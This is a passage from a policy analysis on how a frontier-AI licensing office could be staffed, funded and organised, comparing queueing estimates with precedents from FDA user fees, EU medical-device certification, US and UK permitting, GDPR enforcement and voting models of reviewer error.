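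The two institutes' output is harder to compare with a licensing office's workload. The 40-odd evaluations that NIST reported in May 2026 come to about two a month since the American centre's first agreements with developers in August 2024. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote as AISI's director that its staff had tested more than 30 models, or a little over one a month across two years. The American rate matches the arrival rate in the example above, but the match means little because the American figure includes studies of models already on the market, and an evaluator that works by agreement can choose how deeply to examine each model. The institutes also share some work, such as a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

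The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but a small staff for this kind of work. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 people in the evaluation unit. A few days later, the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear how far the 36 and the 38 overlap.

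Outside estimates of the staff the office needs are about four times the size of its present team. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the work will probably take over 150. Those estimates are for supervising models that are already on sale. An understaffed supervisor can concentrate on the models that worry it most, but an understaffed licensing office still has to review the rest, because they stay off the market until it does.

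The full set of tests on a late-submitted model might take one team about 36 days, so three teams could finish 2.5 reviews a month. With 2.25 applications a month, an application would wait about 98 days on average before review began. A fourth team would cut that wait to 11 days and cost a little over $5 million a year, assuming 15 people per team and using IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Each of the four teams would then have nothing to review for about a third of the time. They could use this slack to build new tests, but a budget office looking for savings would probably consider one team unnecessary.

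### Pay, clearances and former employers

Funding adds reviewers only if suitable people accept the jobs. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and says that senior researchers and team leaders would need more, under special pay authorities. Leading AI companies pay such people several times as much. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same House hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government should recruit them for limited "tours of duty". A Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* would widen the authority to hire technical experts. Tours of duty make recruitment easier, but the office has to train new staff continually.

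Recruitment is also slow at the EU AI Office, and Dagens PS blames the EU's rigid pay scales. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written when the office had about 125 staff, reported that it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's post had closed. The office had attracted good technical people, including one from Google and one from AISI. A tester who moves from AISI to the AI Office helps the office but doesn't increase the total number of testers at the two bodies.

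In the United States, security clearances add further delay. NIST says its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and the executive order's cyber benchmark is also classified. A top-secret clearance commonly takes many months, and non-citizens, including many of the best AI researchers, generally cannot get one. A centre that starts hiring only when a queue appears will therefore get little help with its classified tests until the following year. To avoid this, a centre has to hire in advance for the number of applications it expects, which is hard to justify while the extra staff have nothing to do.

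The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Such people know where a developer's application is likely to be weak, but they may also have friends, shares or future job prospects at the company they are reviewing. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters that involve an employer they left within the past year, so a recent recruit from OpenAI usually could not review one of the largest applicants. Two or three such recusals on the same application would significantly reduce the capacity of a team of 15.

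A small office also depends heavily on a few individuals. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of the American centre, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. A White House official said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. It might do that, but an office this small would find it hard to replace three experienced people.

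### What happened when drug companies paid for reviewers

Congress faced a comparable queue at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the early 1990s, when review of a new medicine often took more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made manufacturers pay for review. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year and is now more than $4 million, and companies also pay annual fees. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would act on applications.

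The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The fees had allowed the FDA to increase its staff reviewing new drugs and biological products by about 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

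Delay fell by almost half, roughly in proportion to the extra staff. If the office had been badly backlogged, the new reviewers should have cut delay by more than that. But approval time also includes the months a company spends answering questions or running another trial, which new FDA reviewers cannot shorten. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new staff from that of the new targets, whose safety consequences are themselves disputed.

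In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of staffing and found that the FDA's reviews became faster as its staff grew, whether the money came from fees or taxes. Fees mattered because Congress had not been willing to provide the money otherwise. The finding suggests that a legislature can speed up licensing with an ordinary appropriation.

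Critics object that a regulator paid by industry comes to depend on it. User fees now cover well over half of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme, and the law that authorises them expires every five years. Before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry, which gives companies a regular say in how the FDA works. The fees paid for faster approval, but the early law barred the agency from spending them on monitoring drugs after approval, so the work that might have caught a bad approval had to compete for other funds. Congress relaxed this restriction only in 2002. The auditors also found that the FDA had to maintain its own spending on drug review to collect the fees, which squeezed its other programmes.

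Defenders reply that a company pays when it files and gets no refund if its application is refused, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. Congress also has to release the money each year, and no single manufacturer supplies much of the total. The alternative in the early 1990s was an agency with too few reviewers, and that shortage also put pressure on the people signing the decisions.

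The reply is weaker for frontier AI in one respect, because a handful of companies would pay nearly all the fees. If a full centre at IFP's $84 million relied entirely on fees and received 27 applications a year, each application would cost about $3.1 million, which is less than a new drug application and a small sum for a leading developer. But the office's budget would depend on each company more than the FDA's depends on any drug company, and this would matter most if a company could threaten to release its models later or abroad. A fixed annual levy on all developers above a certain size would reduce this problem, because the office's income would no longer depend on who applied that year. From the start, the law could let the office spend the levy on post-release monitoring, and Congress could guarantee minimum funding from general taxation.

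Voluntary support would be worse than either a fee or a levy. IFP favours the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST units, including the centre. It presents this as a supplement to public funding, which seems the right limit because a donor can stop giving after being refused a licence, while an applicant still owes its fee. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies supporting a new government AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits. The lab will not issue licences, but a licensing office that needed such credits to run its tests would depend on its applicants' goodwill.

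### When Europe's device certifiers ran short

The European Union's law on medical devices created more review work than anyone could do. Makers of most devices that carry real risk need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has approved to check products. The EU tightened the rules after a French firm, Poly Implant Prothèse, was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a certificate from a German notified body. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for manufacturers from May 2021, required more clinical evidence and a new certificate even for many products that had been on sale for years.

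The regulation also made every notified body reapply for approval under stricter conditions, which often took well over a year, and some gave up. By the end of 2022 fewer than 40 had qualified, about half the number that had worked under the old rules a decade earlier, and each had more to check per product.

When the European Commission proposed a delay in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. At that pace, it expected about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, by which time more than 20,000 old ones would expire. MedTech Europe, the industry association, put the typical time to certification at 13 to 18 months. Notified bodies complained that many manufacturers submitted incomplete files. In the queue formula, the arrival rate λ had risen above the service rate μ, so waiting would not have cleared the backlog.

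A shortage of reviewers had lengthened the queue, so in March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for medical devices to meet the stricter safety standard. For manufacturers that applied by May 2024, the deadline moved from that month to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The extension kept useful devices in hospitals and was probably the right choice by then, but it also let thousands of products stay on sale for more than four extra years without anyone having checked them against the stricter standard.

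Most of those devices were already in use, and patients would have suffered if they had disappeared. A new frontier model has no users yet, so an AI licensing office could hold it back with less immediate harm. The office would lose much of this advantage if the law also covered models already on the market, because it would then face its largest backlog in its first months, when it had the fewest trained staff.

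### Could private evaluators fill the gap?

Private evaluators can pay market salaries and hire across borders, so they might add capacity by recruiting people who would never take a government job. An office could also keep several firms under contract and call on them when releases cluster, instead of paying its own staff to wait. A draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan takes a similar approach. According to Transformer, the American centre would license independent organisations to audit models, and frontier companies would have to use one but could ignore its recommendations.

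Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's small unit. These evaluators recruit from much the same group of specialists as the government institutes, so an office that outsourced too much might lose its own testers to contractors. Gottheimer, arguing for mandatory government review, says that outside testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace it. He is defending his own bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute for the classified parts of a review. The federally funded research centres that Mingyan Liu proposes as assessors would suit those parts better.

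Accrediting private evaluators also takes time, as it did with Europe's notified bodies. Government officials have to assess each firm, and those able to judge whether a firm can test a frontier model are the same people the office needs for testing. If accreditation took a year, a law that relied on private evaluators from its first day would face a shortage of them, as Europe did with notified bodies.

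Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A licensing law could fix this by making access compulsory. It would also have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluator, a question on which there is unusually good evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report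 falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Repeating a measurement is harder for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack than for a smokestack's emissions, and assigning evaluators at random requires a pool of interchangeable firms, which frontier AI does not yet have. Still, an office could choose the evaluator itself, pay it from the levy and repeat a sample of its tests. Private firms would then be most useful for work that the office can define in advance and check easily, such as running standard capability tests, attempting a set number of jailbreaks or inspecting a developer's security controls. Public staff would still interpret ambiguous results, handle classified tests and decide on the licence, and the office would need enough of them to keep some spare capacity.

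## Merging several approvals into one office

Adding reviewers shortens a queue, but a developer that needs approval from several authorities has to wait in several queues. In other fields, governments have responded by promising applicants a "one-stop shop". The term covers at least four arrangements, which remove different delays.

The mildest form of merger is a shared portal. The applicant files once, on one website, and the authorities still decide separately. A portal saves the days that applicants spend on duplicate forms and officials spend forwarding files, but it doesn't change the reviews or the queues.

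A lead agency goes further and sets a joint timetable for all the authorities. It can prevent delays where a file sits idle because the next authority did not know it was coming, and it can start reviews that don't depend on each other at the same time. Each authority keeps its own staff, queue and power to refuse.

A single authority issues the only permission, and other bodies can at most advise it. The applicant no longer faces contradictory conditions, or a refusal from the fifth authority after four have agreed. The authority can also move reviewers to wherever the work is. But the public loses several independent vetoes, any of which might have stopped a dangerous product.

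In a union of states such as the European Union, one member state's authority can decide for all the others. The applicant then goes through one review instead of 27, but the work goes to whichever country most applicants have chosen as their base.

### Sequence, parallel work and shared queues

Under the formula W = 1/(μ − λ), a team that receives two applications a month and can finish 2.5 takes an average of two months from filing to decision. Suppose a frontier model needs approval from three authorities, each with a team like this.

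| Route | Mean time to the last decision | Applications with every decision after two months |
|---|---|---|
| One authority only | 2 months | 63% |
| Three authorities in sequence | 6 months | 8% |
| Three independent authorities in parallel | about 3.7 months | 25% |

Three reviews run in sequence take six months on average, the sum of their mean durations. If they run in parallel, the applicant waits only for the slowest authority. On average, the first decision arrives after two thirds of a month, the second a month later and the last two months after that, for a total of 3.7 months. Starting the reviews together therefore saves 2.3 months without reducing any reviewer's work.

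The average of 3.7 months holds only if the three queues are independent. In practice the same applications reach all three authorities on the same day, so the queues tend to be long at the same time, and the average would be nearer 3.2 months. Parallel review can also waste work, because if one authority refuses the model early, the others have started reviews that nobody needs. And some reviews can't start together, because one uses the results of another. Testers can attack a model's safeguards on the first day, but nobody can judge whether the safeguards are strong enough before knowing how dangerous the model would be without them.

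A shared queue saves time in a different way. Take two separate teams, each with its own two applications a month and its own two-month average. If the four applications instead form one line, and each goes to whichever team is free, the average falls to about 1.1 months. The formula for two teams is

W = 1/(μ(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is utilisation, here 80%, and μ is still 2.5 reviews a month for each team. A review takes 12 days as before, but the wait before it drops from 48 days to about 21. With separate queues, one team is sometimes idle while files pile up at the other, and a shared queue prevents that.

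Pooling reviewers saves time only if they can do each other's work. A specialist in software exploits who finishes early cannot judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus. If every model needs both a cyber and a biology review, a merged office still has two queues. It can cut the average time from four months to three by running the reviews in parallel, but pooling the staff saves no further time.

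A licensing office could still pool its other staff. The engineers who connect a model to the test software can work on either subject, as can the lawyers, the security inspectors and many of the people who attack safeguards. Even a few reviewers with skills in both subjects might help disproportionately. In a 1995 study of car factories, William Jordan and Stephen Graves showed that plants able to make only two products each can achieve most of the benefit of plants able to make everything, if the pairs overlap in a chain. But it may not be possible to train a virologist to judge cyberattacks in a reasonable time, and an office that budgets for the full pooling gain before it has reviewers with both skills will be understaffed.

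### A joint timetable for American infrastructure

Pipelines, power lines and mines in the United States often need permits from many federal agencies. In 2015 Congress passed a law known as FAST-41, which created a lead-agency system for large projects and a Permitting Council to run it. The council's members include the deputy heads of 13 agencies. According to the Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), a project's sponsor chooses whether to apply. The agencies then meet, list every permit the project needs and agree a timetable, which they post on a public website. The council's executive director must approve significant changes to the timetable. If the agencies disagree about it, the director mediates, and after 30 days the dispute goes to the head of the White House budget office, according to slides hosted by AAPA, the port authorities' association.

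FAST-41 does not change the depth of any environmental review or the grounds for refusing a permit, and it does not entitle a project to be reviewed before others, so it tests coordination more or less in isolation. In fiscal 2025 the system had 52 active projects of this kind and completed six. The council also listed 35 "transparency projects", whose timetables are public but whose sponsors get no coordinated plan or dispute procedure.

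The Bipartisan Policy Center reports the council's claim that, for fiscal 2020, FAST-41 projects took about 2.5 years to complete an environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of review, compared with 4.5 years for the average statement between 2010 and 2018. By June 2024, the FAST-41 average had risen to about four years, and 32% of the projects had exceeded 4.5 years, according to ACORE's *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, a submission from the renewable energy industry.

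The agencies may have become slower, but the early figure probably understated how long reviews took. An average of reviews completed in a programme's first five years covers mostly quick ones, because the slow ones are still open. A new licensing office's first-year average would be too low for the same reason.

*Infrastructure Projects* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the council had not issued the baseline schedules that the law required for each sector. Without them, nobody could properly judge whether FAST-41 had improved anything. The auditors also criticised the draft schedules for ignoring risks such as incomplete applications. In 2021, six years after the law passed, they confirmed that the council had corrected these faults.

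The best independent figures, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026), are mixed. The median impact statement took 30 months for projects inside the programme and 53 months for Department of Transportation projects on the same public website. Permits to fill wetlands and other waters took longer inside the programme, with a median of 28 months compared with about 10 for the transport projects. The programme mostly takes projects that cost over $200 million, so neither comparison isolates the effect of coordination, and the centre warns against generalising from its figures.

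The data are more useful on parallel work. Pipelines needed 8.4 permits on average and had five of them under review at a time. Conventional energy projects had much less overlap. Some permits have to follow others. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, can allow building in wetlands only after identifying the least damaging practicable alternative, which requires a finished comparison of the alternatives. But the centre also found less overlap in 11 of 15 types of infrastructure once it left out the environmental reviews. It suggests that the main review gives agencies a common schedule and set of data, and that they return to their own timetables when it ends. An AI licensing office could use a shared test plan in the same way, provided the plan lasts until the final decision.

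The Permitting Council also reports that after the Forest Service replaced paper applications for special uses of its land with an online system, the number exceeding the legal limit of 270 days fell by 84%, though it gives no totals. The Forest Service automated its workflow and streamlined its internal reviews at the same time, so online filing alone did not produce the gain. The system also served only one agency, and the internal processes behind a portal shared by several agencies would be harder to reform.

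Another success in the report comes from lighter review and has little to do with coordination. For a group of gas wells in an East Texas forest, the Forest Service expects to finish its environmental review 67% sooner because it plans to use exemptions in place of a full assessment. One exemption relies on an assessment that another agency completed in May 2025. If that assessment still fits the site, repeating it would be wasteful. But if an office reported such cases together with better-coordinated ones, readers couldn't tell whether it had become more efficient or less careful.

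### One decision under Britain's Planning Act

England and Wales went further with the Planning Act 2008. A large power station, railway or reservoir can obtain a single development consent order instead of several permissions. The Planning Inspectorate examines the application, and a government minister, the Secretary of State, decides. The law sets time limits for most of the stages after filing (National Infrastructure Commission, *Delivering net zero, climate resilience and growth*, 2023). The Planning Inspectorate (2026) reports average durations for some of these stages.

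| Stage | Time limit | Average for projects finishing the stage in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before filing | none | 24 months |
| Check that the application is complete | 28 days | not reported |
| Preparation for the examination | none | 4.7 months |
| Examination | 6 months | 5.8 months |
| Recommendation to the minister | 3 months | 2.9 months |
| Minister's decision | 3 months, which the minister can extend | not reported |

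The inspectors kept within their time limits on average. Preparation for the examination, which has no limit, took 4.7 months, although in 2023 the commission had described three months as usual. The stage before applicants filed was by far the longest.

At first the Act seemed to work well. The UK government's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure* action plan contrasts an average of about four years under the new system with the eight years that Heathrow's Terminal 5 spent in the old one. Terminal 5 was a notoriously long case, so the comparison is generous to the new system. More worryingly, the National Infrastructure Commission found that the average time from the start of preparation to consent rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021.

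Most of that increase came before filing. The UK government's *Planning Reform Working Paper* (2025) reports that average preparation time rose from 14 months in 2013 to 27 months in 2021, which accounts for 13 months of a total increase of about 19. *Planning reform*, from the planners' professional body RTPI, reports that the average decision time has grown by five months since 2012. The years don't match exactly, but the two changes together account for nearly all of the slowdown.

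The time limits probably pushed some of the work into the stage before filing, which has no limit, since an applicant with only six months to defend a project before inspectors has good reason to prepare for every question. The Act's designers wanted this, and asked for consultation and environmental surveys before filing. But that stage also grew for other reasons. The UK government blames unclear consultation rules, which led applicants to consult more people, for longer and more often than the law required. The National Infrastructure Commission adds that ministers had let their policy statements go out of date, so inspectors and applicants had to argue about what the policy was. It also found developers collecting up to three years of environmental data, some of which other developers had recently collected nearby. Lawsuits made everyone more cautious, as the share of projects that opponents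 challenged in court rose to 58% from a long-term average of 10%.

The last limit in the table can also be extended, because Part 6 of the Act, *Deciding applications for orders granting development consent*, allows the Secretary of State to set a later date. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the minister moved the decision on the North Falls offshore wind farm from 28 January to 28 April 2026 to obtain information that had not been available during the examination. That may well have been the right choice, but such extensions have become common. RTPI reports that the share of delayed projects rose from 20% in 2012–2016 to 43% afterwards. In one extreme case, the AQUIND electricity cable had spent more than 2,000 days in the process, according to Cavendish Consulting's *How DCO timescales have changed*, and its promoters were still waiting for a new decision after winning a court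 case against the original refusal.

Britain is now trying to shorten the preparation stage itself. Several legal duties to consult before filing ended on 24 July 2026 (Minhinick, *Statutory consultation falls away for DCO projects*, 2026). The government says the change will save up to 12 months (Infrastructure Intelligence, *Government confirms reforms to NSIP planning*, 2026). Little is lost if the extra consultation was mostly defensive paperwork. But if it helped neighbours and conservation bodies find real faults, those faults will turn up during the examination, when changing the design costs more, or nobody will find them. The first figures for 2026 show preparation taking 2.6 years, but they cannot settle this because they cover only the four projects that had finished that stage by mid-June, before the change.

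An AI licensing office with a 30-day limit could easily produce the same pattern. Its officials would ask developers to hold informal meetings, submit drafts and answer questions before filing, and would then decide nearly every complete application on time. This preparation causes little delay if it happens while the model is still training. The harm begins when a finished model has to wait for deployment because the office does not yet consider the application complete.

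### Europe's data protection cases in Dublin

Under the GDPR, the European Union data protection law that has applied since 2018, a company that handles personal data across Europe deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. That authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other countries' authorities can object. If they cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became responsible for a large share of Europe's most important cases.

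Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) that Ireland had become the bottleneck for all of Europe. By their count, 98% of 164 major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The Irish authority rejected this, pointing to the many complaints it closes by agreement, without a formal ruling. It also argued that large investigations need time because companies will challenge any procedural mistake in court.

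The authority can support the first part of that reply with numbers. By the end of 2024 it had concluded 82% of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025). This is compatible with Ryan and Toner's percentage because they counted major cases in 2021, whereas the authority counted all valid cross-border complaints over more than six years, including many that ended in a settlement. A cumulative share also shows very little about speed, since an office that took five years over every complaint would still have concluded most of its early ones by now.

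Comparing new cases with concluded ones is more informative. The Data Protection Commission reports that it concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up 43% on the year before. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, puts the number received at 315 and the number rejected or dismissed at 34. It also lists 163 amicable settlements. If these are among the 208, as seems likely, the number of open complaints grew by at least 73, but if they are additional, it fell. The figures for all types of case are clearer. The authority received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, leaving a gap of about 4,400. Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2025* reports that this directly affected response times. The authority fell behind even though it was fairly large and improving. It had 295 staff at the end of the year,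 according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, and had recently gained a third commissioner.

Staff shortages were only part of the problem. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the slow investigations to differences in national procedure, which made it harder for the authorities to work together on one case. The right to object can also add months. In December 2020 Ireland circulated a draft decision against WhatsApp with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected and the board intervened. This added eight months, but it gave the decision a real second check, which raised the fine to €225 million in August 2021.

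Such conflicts have become rarer. Final decisions under the shared procedure reached 572 across Europe in 2025, but the board made no binding decisions of this kind in 2024 or 2025. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* relays the board's view that this shows growing consensus. Lead authorities may also now anticipate objections and draft accordingly, which would likewise save time by avoiding disputes.

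The EU's remedy is Regulation 2025/2518, published in December 2025. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains that a lead authority will have 15 months to send the other authorities a draft decision, with a possible 12-month extension in exceptionally complex cases. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes an early resolution procedure, a simplified form of cooperation for easier cases and a shared electronic file. These rules apply only to cases opened after 2 April 2027, but they would have made a difference to the largest earlier ones. Ireland began investigating TikTok's data transfers to China in September 2021 and decided in April 2025 to fine the company €530 million. Even with the extension, the new 27-month limit would have required a draft by the end of 2023.

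The regulation does not, however, give Dublin more investigators or move any cases elsewhere. The shared file and common procedures should save some work in each case. If arrivals still exceed capacity, the authority will have to miss its deadlines or investigate less.

Delay in a licensing system harms the applicant, who can't start without approval, whereas a slow Irish investigation mostly harms the people who complained, because the company usually carries on in the meantime. AI developers would therefore strongly prefer a fast lead authority and could choose their European base accordingly, which gives small countries a reason to compete on speed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already have subsidiaries in Dublin. The EU avoided this problem in its AI Act by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models, although the Commission now faces the same staffing question.

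### Britain's proposal for a nuclear commission

In 2025 the British government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, chaired by the former competition regulator John Fingleton, why nuclear projects had become so slow and expensive. A new reactor needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, environmental permits from another agency and a development consent order under the Planning Act, and other bodies advise on wildlife and landscape. The taskforce's final report, published that November, called the system fragmented and too averse to risk. Its 47 recommendations included creating a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to act as one decision-maker across the regulators and planning bodies, and merging the civil and defence nuclear safety regulators.

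The case for a commission is that each existing body is responsible for one risk, and none has to weigh the risks against each other. An environmental regulator can demand a costly change to a power station's cooling system, and a safety regulator can demand another that works against it, without either having to consider the total cost or the harm of not building the station. A single authority with the final word could solve this, but a joint timetable would not, because the bodies would still be free to disagree at the deadline.

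Conservation groups including the Wildlife Trusts objected strongly to the report, mostly because other recommendations would loosen the rules protecting habitats. They also disputed how much those rules had contributed to the high costs. The taskforce proposed the single commission and the lighter environmental rules as one package, so if British reactors get faster approval in the 2030s, it will be hard to tell how much of the gain came from merging the decisions and how much from checking less.

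Another objection to merging is that Parliament has to pass a law, staff have to change employers, and experienced inspectors may leave during the move. The gain is also limited where regulators already cooperate. The nuclear and environmental regulators have long assessed new reactor designs jointly, yet their assessment of the Chinese-designed HPR1000 took about five years, from 2017 to 2022. Most of that time went into the engineering review and the applicant's answers, which a commission would also need.

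In its November 2025 budget, the government accepted the principle of all the recommendations. It promised a full plan within three months and aimed to complete the changes within two years, subject to legislation. This support gives the proposal political weight but is not evidence that the commission would be faster. For now, the proposal is best read as an account of the problems that a joint timetable doesn't solve.

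### Telling an efficient office from a bottleneck

An outsider can usually tell whether a licensing office controls the approval process by asking what happens when another agency is late. If the office can only send a reminder, its timetable only predicts when the agencies will finish. To control the process, it needs the power to set binding deadlines for the other agencies, settle disputes between them within a few weeks, and stop them from reopening questions it has decided. This will be hardest with security agencies, whose findings are classified and whose heads may outrank the licensing director. The office should therefore publish how often each agency missed a deadline and who agreed to the extension, even when it can't publish what the agency found.

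The dates in the files also show whether the reviews run in parallel. One measure is the total number of days spent on all the reviews, divided by the number of days from the start of the first to the end of the last. Three 20-day reviews completed within 25 days give a ratio of 2.4. The same reviews done one after another give a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio means there were gaps between reviews. A low ratio may be justified, since some reviews need earlier results, but the office should be able to name the results it was waiting for.

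The number of decisions a year is a poor measure of spare capacity because it can rise while the queue grows. The office should report utilisation separately for cyber specialists, biologists and the staff it can pool. An average of 70% could hide a biology team at 95%, and every application that needs a biology review would wait for that team. The number and age of open applications would show the problem earlier than the average time to a decision, which excludes cases still waiting.

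The choice of starting date matters just as much. Suppose a developer first contacts the office on 1 March, finishes its model on 1 June, files a complete application on 1 July after a month of informal questions, and receives its licence on 31 July. The office took 30 days from filing, but the developer waited 60 days with a finished model, and the two sides were in contact for five months. An efficient office would publish all three figures and count the developers who gave up before filing.

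## How the number of independent checks changes the errors

When a model needs approval from three authorities, any one of them can block it. Replacing three decisions with one therefore changes how often the government wrongly approves or wrongly blocks a model, as well as how long review takes.

Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a formula for combining such judgements. If n reviewers each approve a model with probability p, and a licence needs at least k approvals, the probability of a licence is

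h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. In this example p is 0.9 for a safe model and 0.2 for a dangerous one.

| Rule for granting a licence | Dangerous models licensed | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three reviewers must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
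| Any one of three can approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Merging only the paperwork, through a shared portal or a joint timetable, doesn't change the error rates because all three vetoes remain. If one reviewer replaces three, the office licenses 25 times as many dangerous models and refuses far fewer safe ones. If the office keeps three reviewers but lets two outvote the third, it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than it would with a single reviewer, but still licenses 13 times as many dangerous models as it would with three vetoes.

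Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had earlier compared the two extremes, a hierarchy in which every level must approve a project and a polyarchy in which any one unit can approve it alone. AI licensing could become a polyarchy by accident if a developer can resubmit a rejected model unchanged until it reaches a more lenient reviewer. Three attempts would then give a dangerous model a 48.8% chance of a licence. An office can prevent this by requiring a repair or new evidence before it reopens a case.

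### Choosing between a veto and a vote

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models submitted are dangerous. Compared with a two-of-three vote, requiring all three approvals stops about 10 more dangerous models and refuses about 219 more safe ones. It is therefore the better rule only if licensing a dangerous model does at least 23 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That ratio seems plausible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but much less so for one that writes convincing spam. A refused developer can also repair its model and apply again, so a false refusal does less harm than the loss of the whole product.

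The right rule also depends on how good the reviewers are. If each caught 95% of dangerous models and objected to only 5% of safe ones, the harm would have to be about 171 times as great to justify requiring all three approvals. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that when reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as they improve. An office might therefore start with vetoes while its tests are crude and relax the vetoes once it has evidence that the tests have improved.

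The office can reduce the cost of a three-team vote by giving the model to two teams first and calling in a third only when they disagree. In this example, the first two teams disagree on 18% of safe models and 32% of dangerous ones. The error rates are the same as for a full vote, and the average application needs about 2.2 reviews.

Voting works only if the reviewers are answering the same question. Separate authorities usually check different things, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Suppose a model is dangerous only because of its cyber abilities. The cyber specialist misses the danger 20% of the time, and the other two object only by mistake. If each reviewer has a veto, the model gets a licence 16.2% of the time, hardly better than with one reviewer, while the office still refuses 27.1% of safe models. With a two-of-three vote, the dangerous model gets a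 licence 84.6% of the time, because the other two specialists usually outvote the one who found the problem.

Three authorities that review different subjects thus provide much less protection than three independent checks on the same subject would. A merged office could do better by assigning two cyber teams to the cyber question and not letting biologists or lawyers outvote them. It should also treat a demonstrated fault differently from an opinion. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers tell one another only "yes" or "no", but a tester can show the others a working attack, which will still work however they vote.

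### The case for duplication in government

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping agencies, which administrators have often regarded as waste, in a paper that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes at length. He borrowed the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes by giving several machines the same data and accepting the majority's answer. Landau argued that as overlap increases, costs grow by addition while failures shrink by multiplication. In the example above, each extra veto adds one review and cuts the share of dangerous models that get licensed to a fifth, from 20% to 4% to 0.8%.

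He also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors. A lone reviewer who passes a dangerous model may not learn of the mistake until someone misuses the model. When two reviewers disagree, the office knows immediately that one of them is wrong and can find out why.

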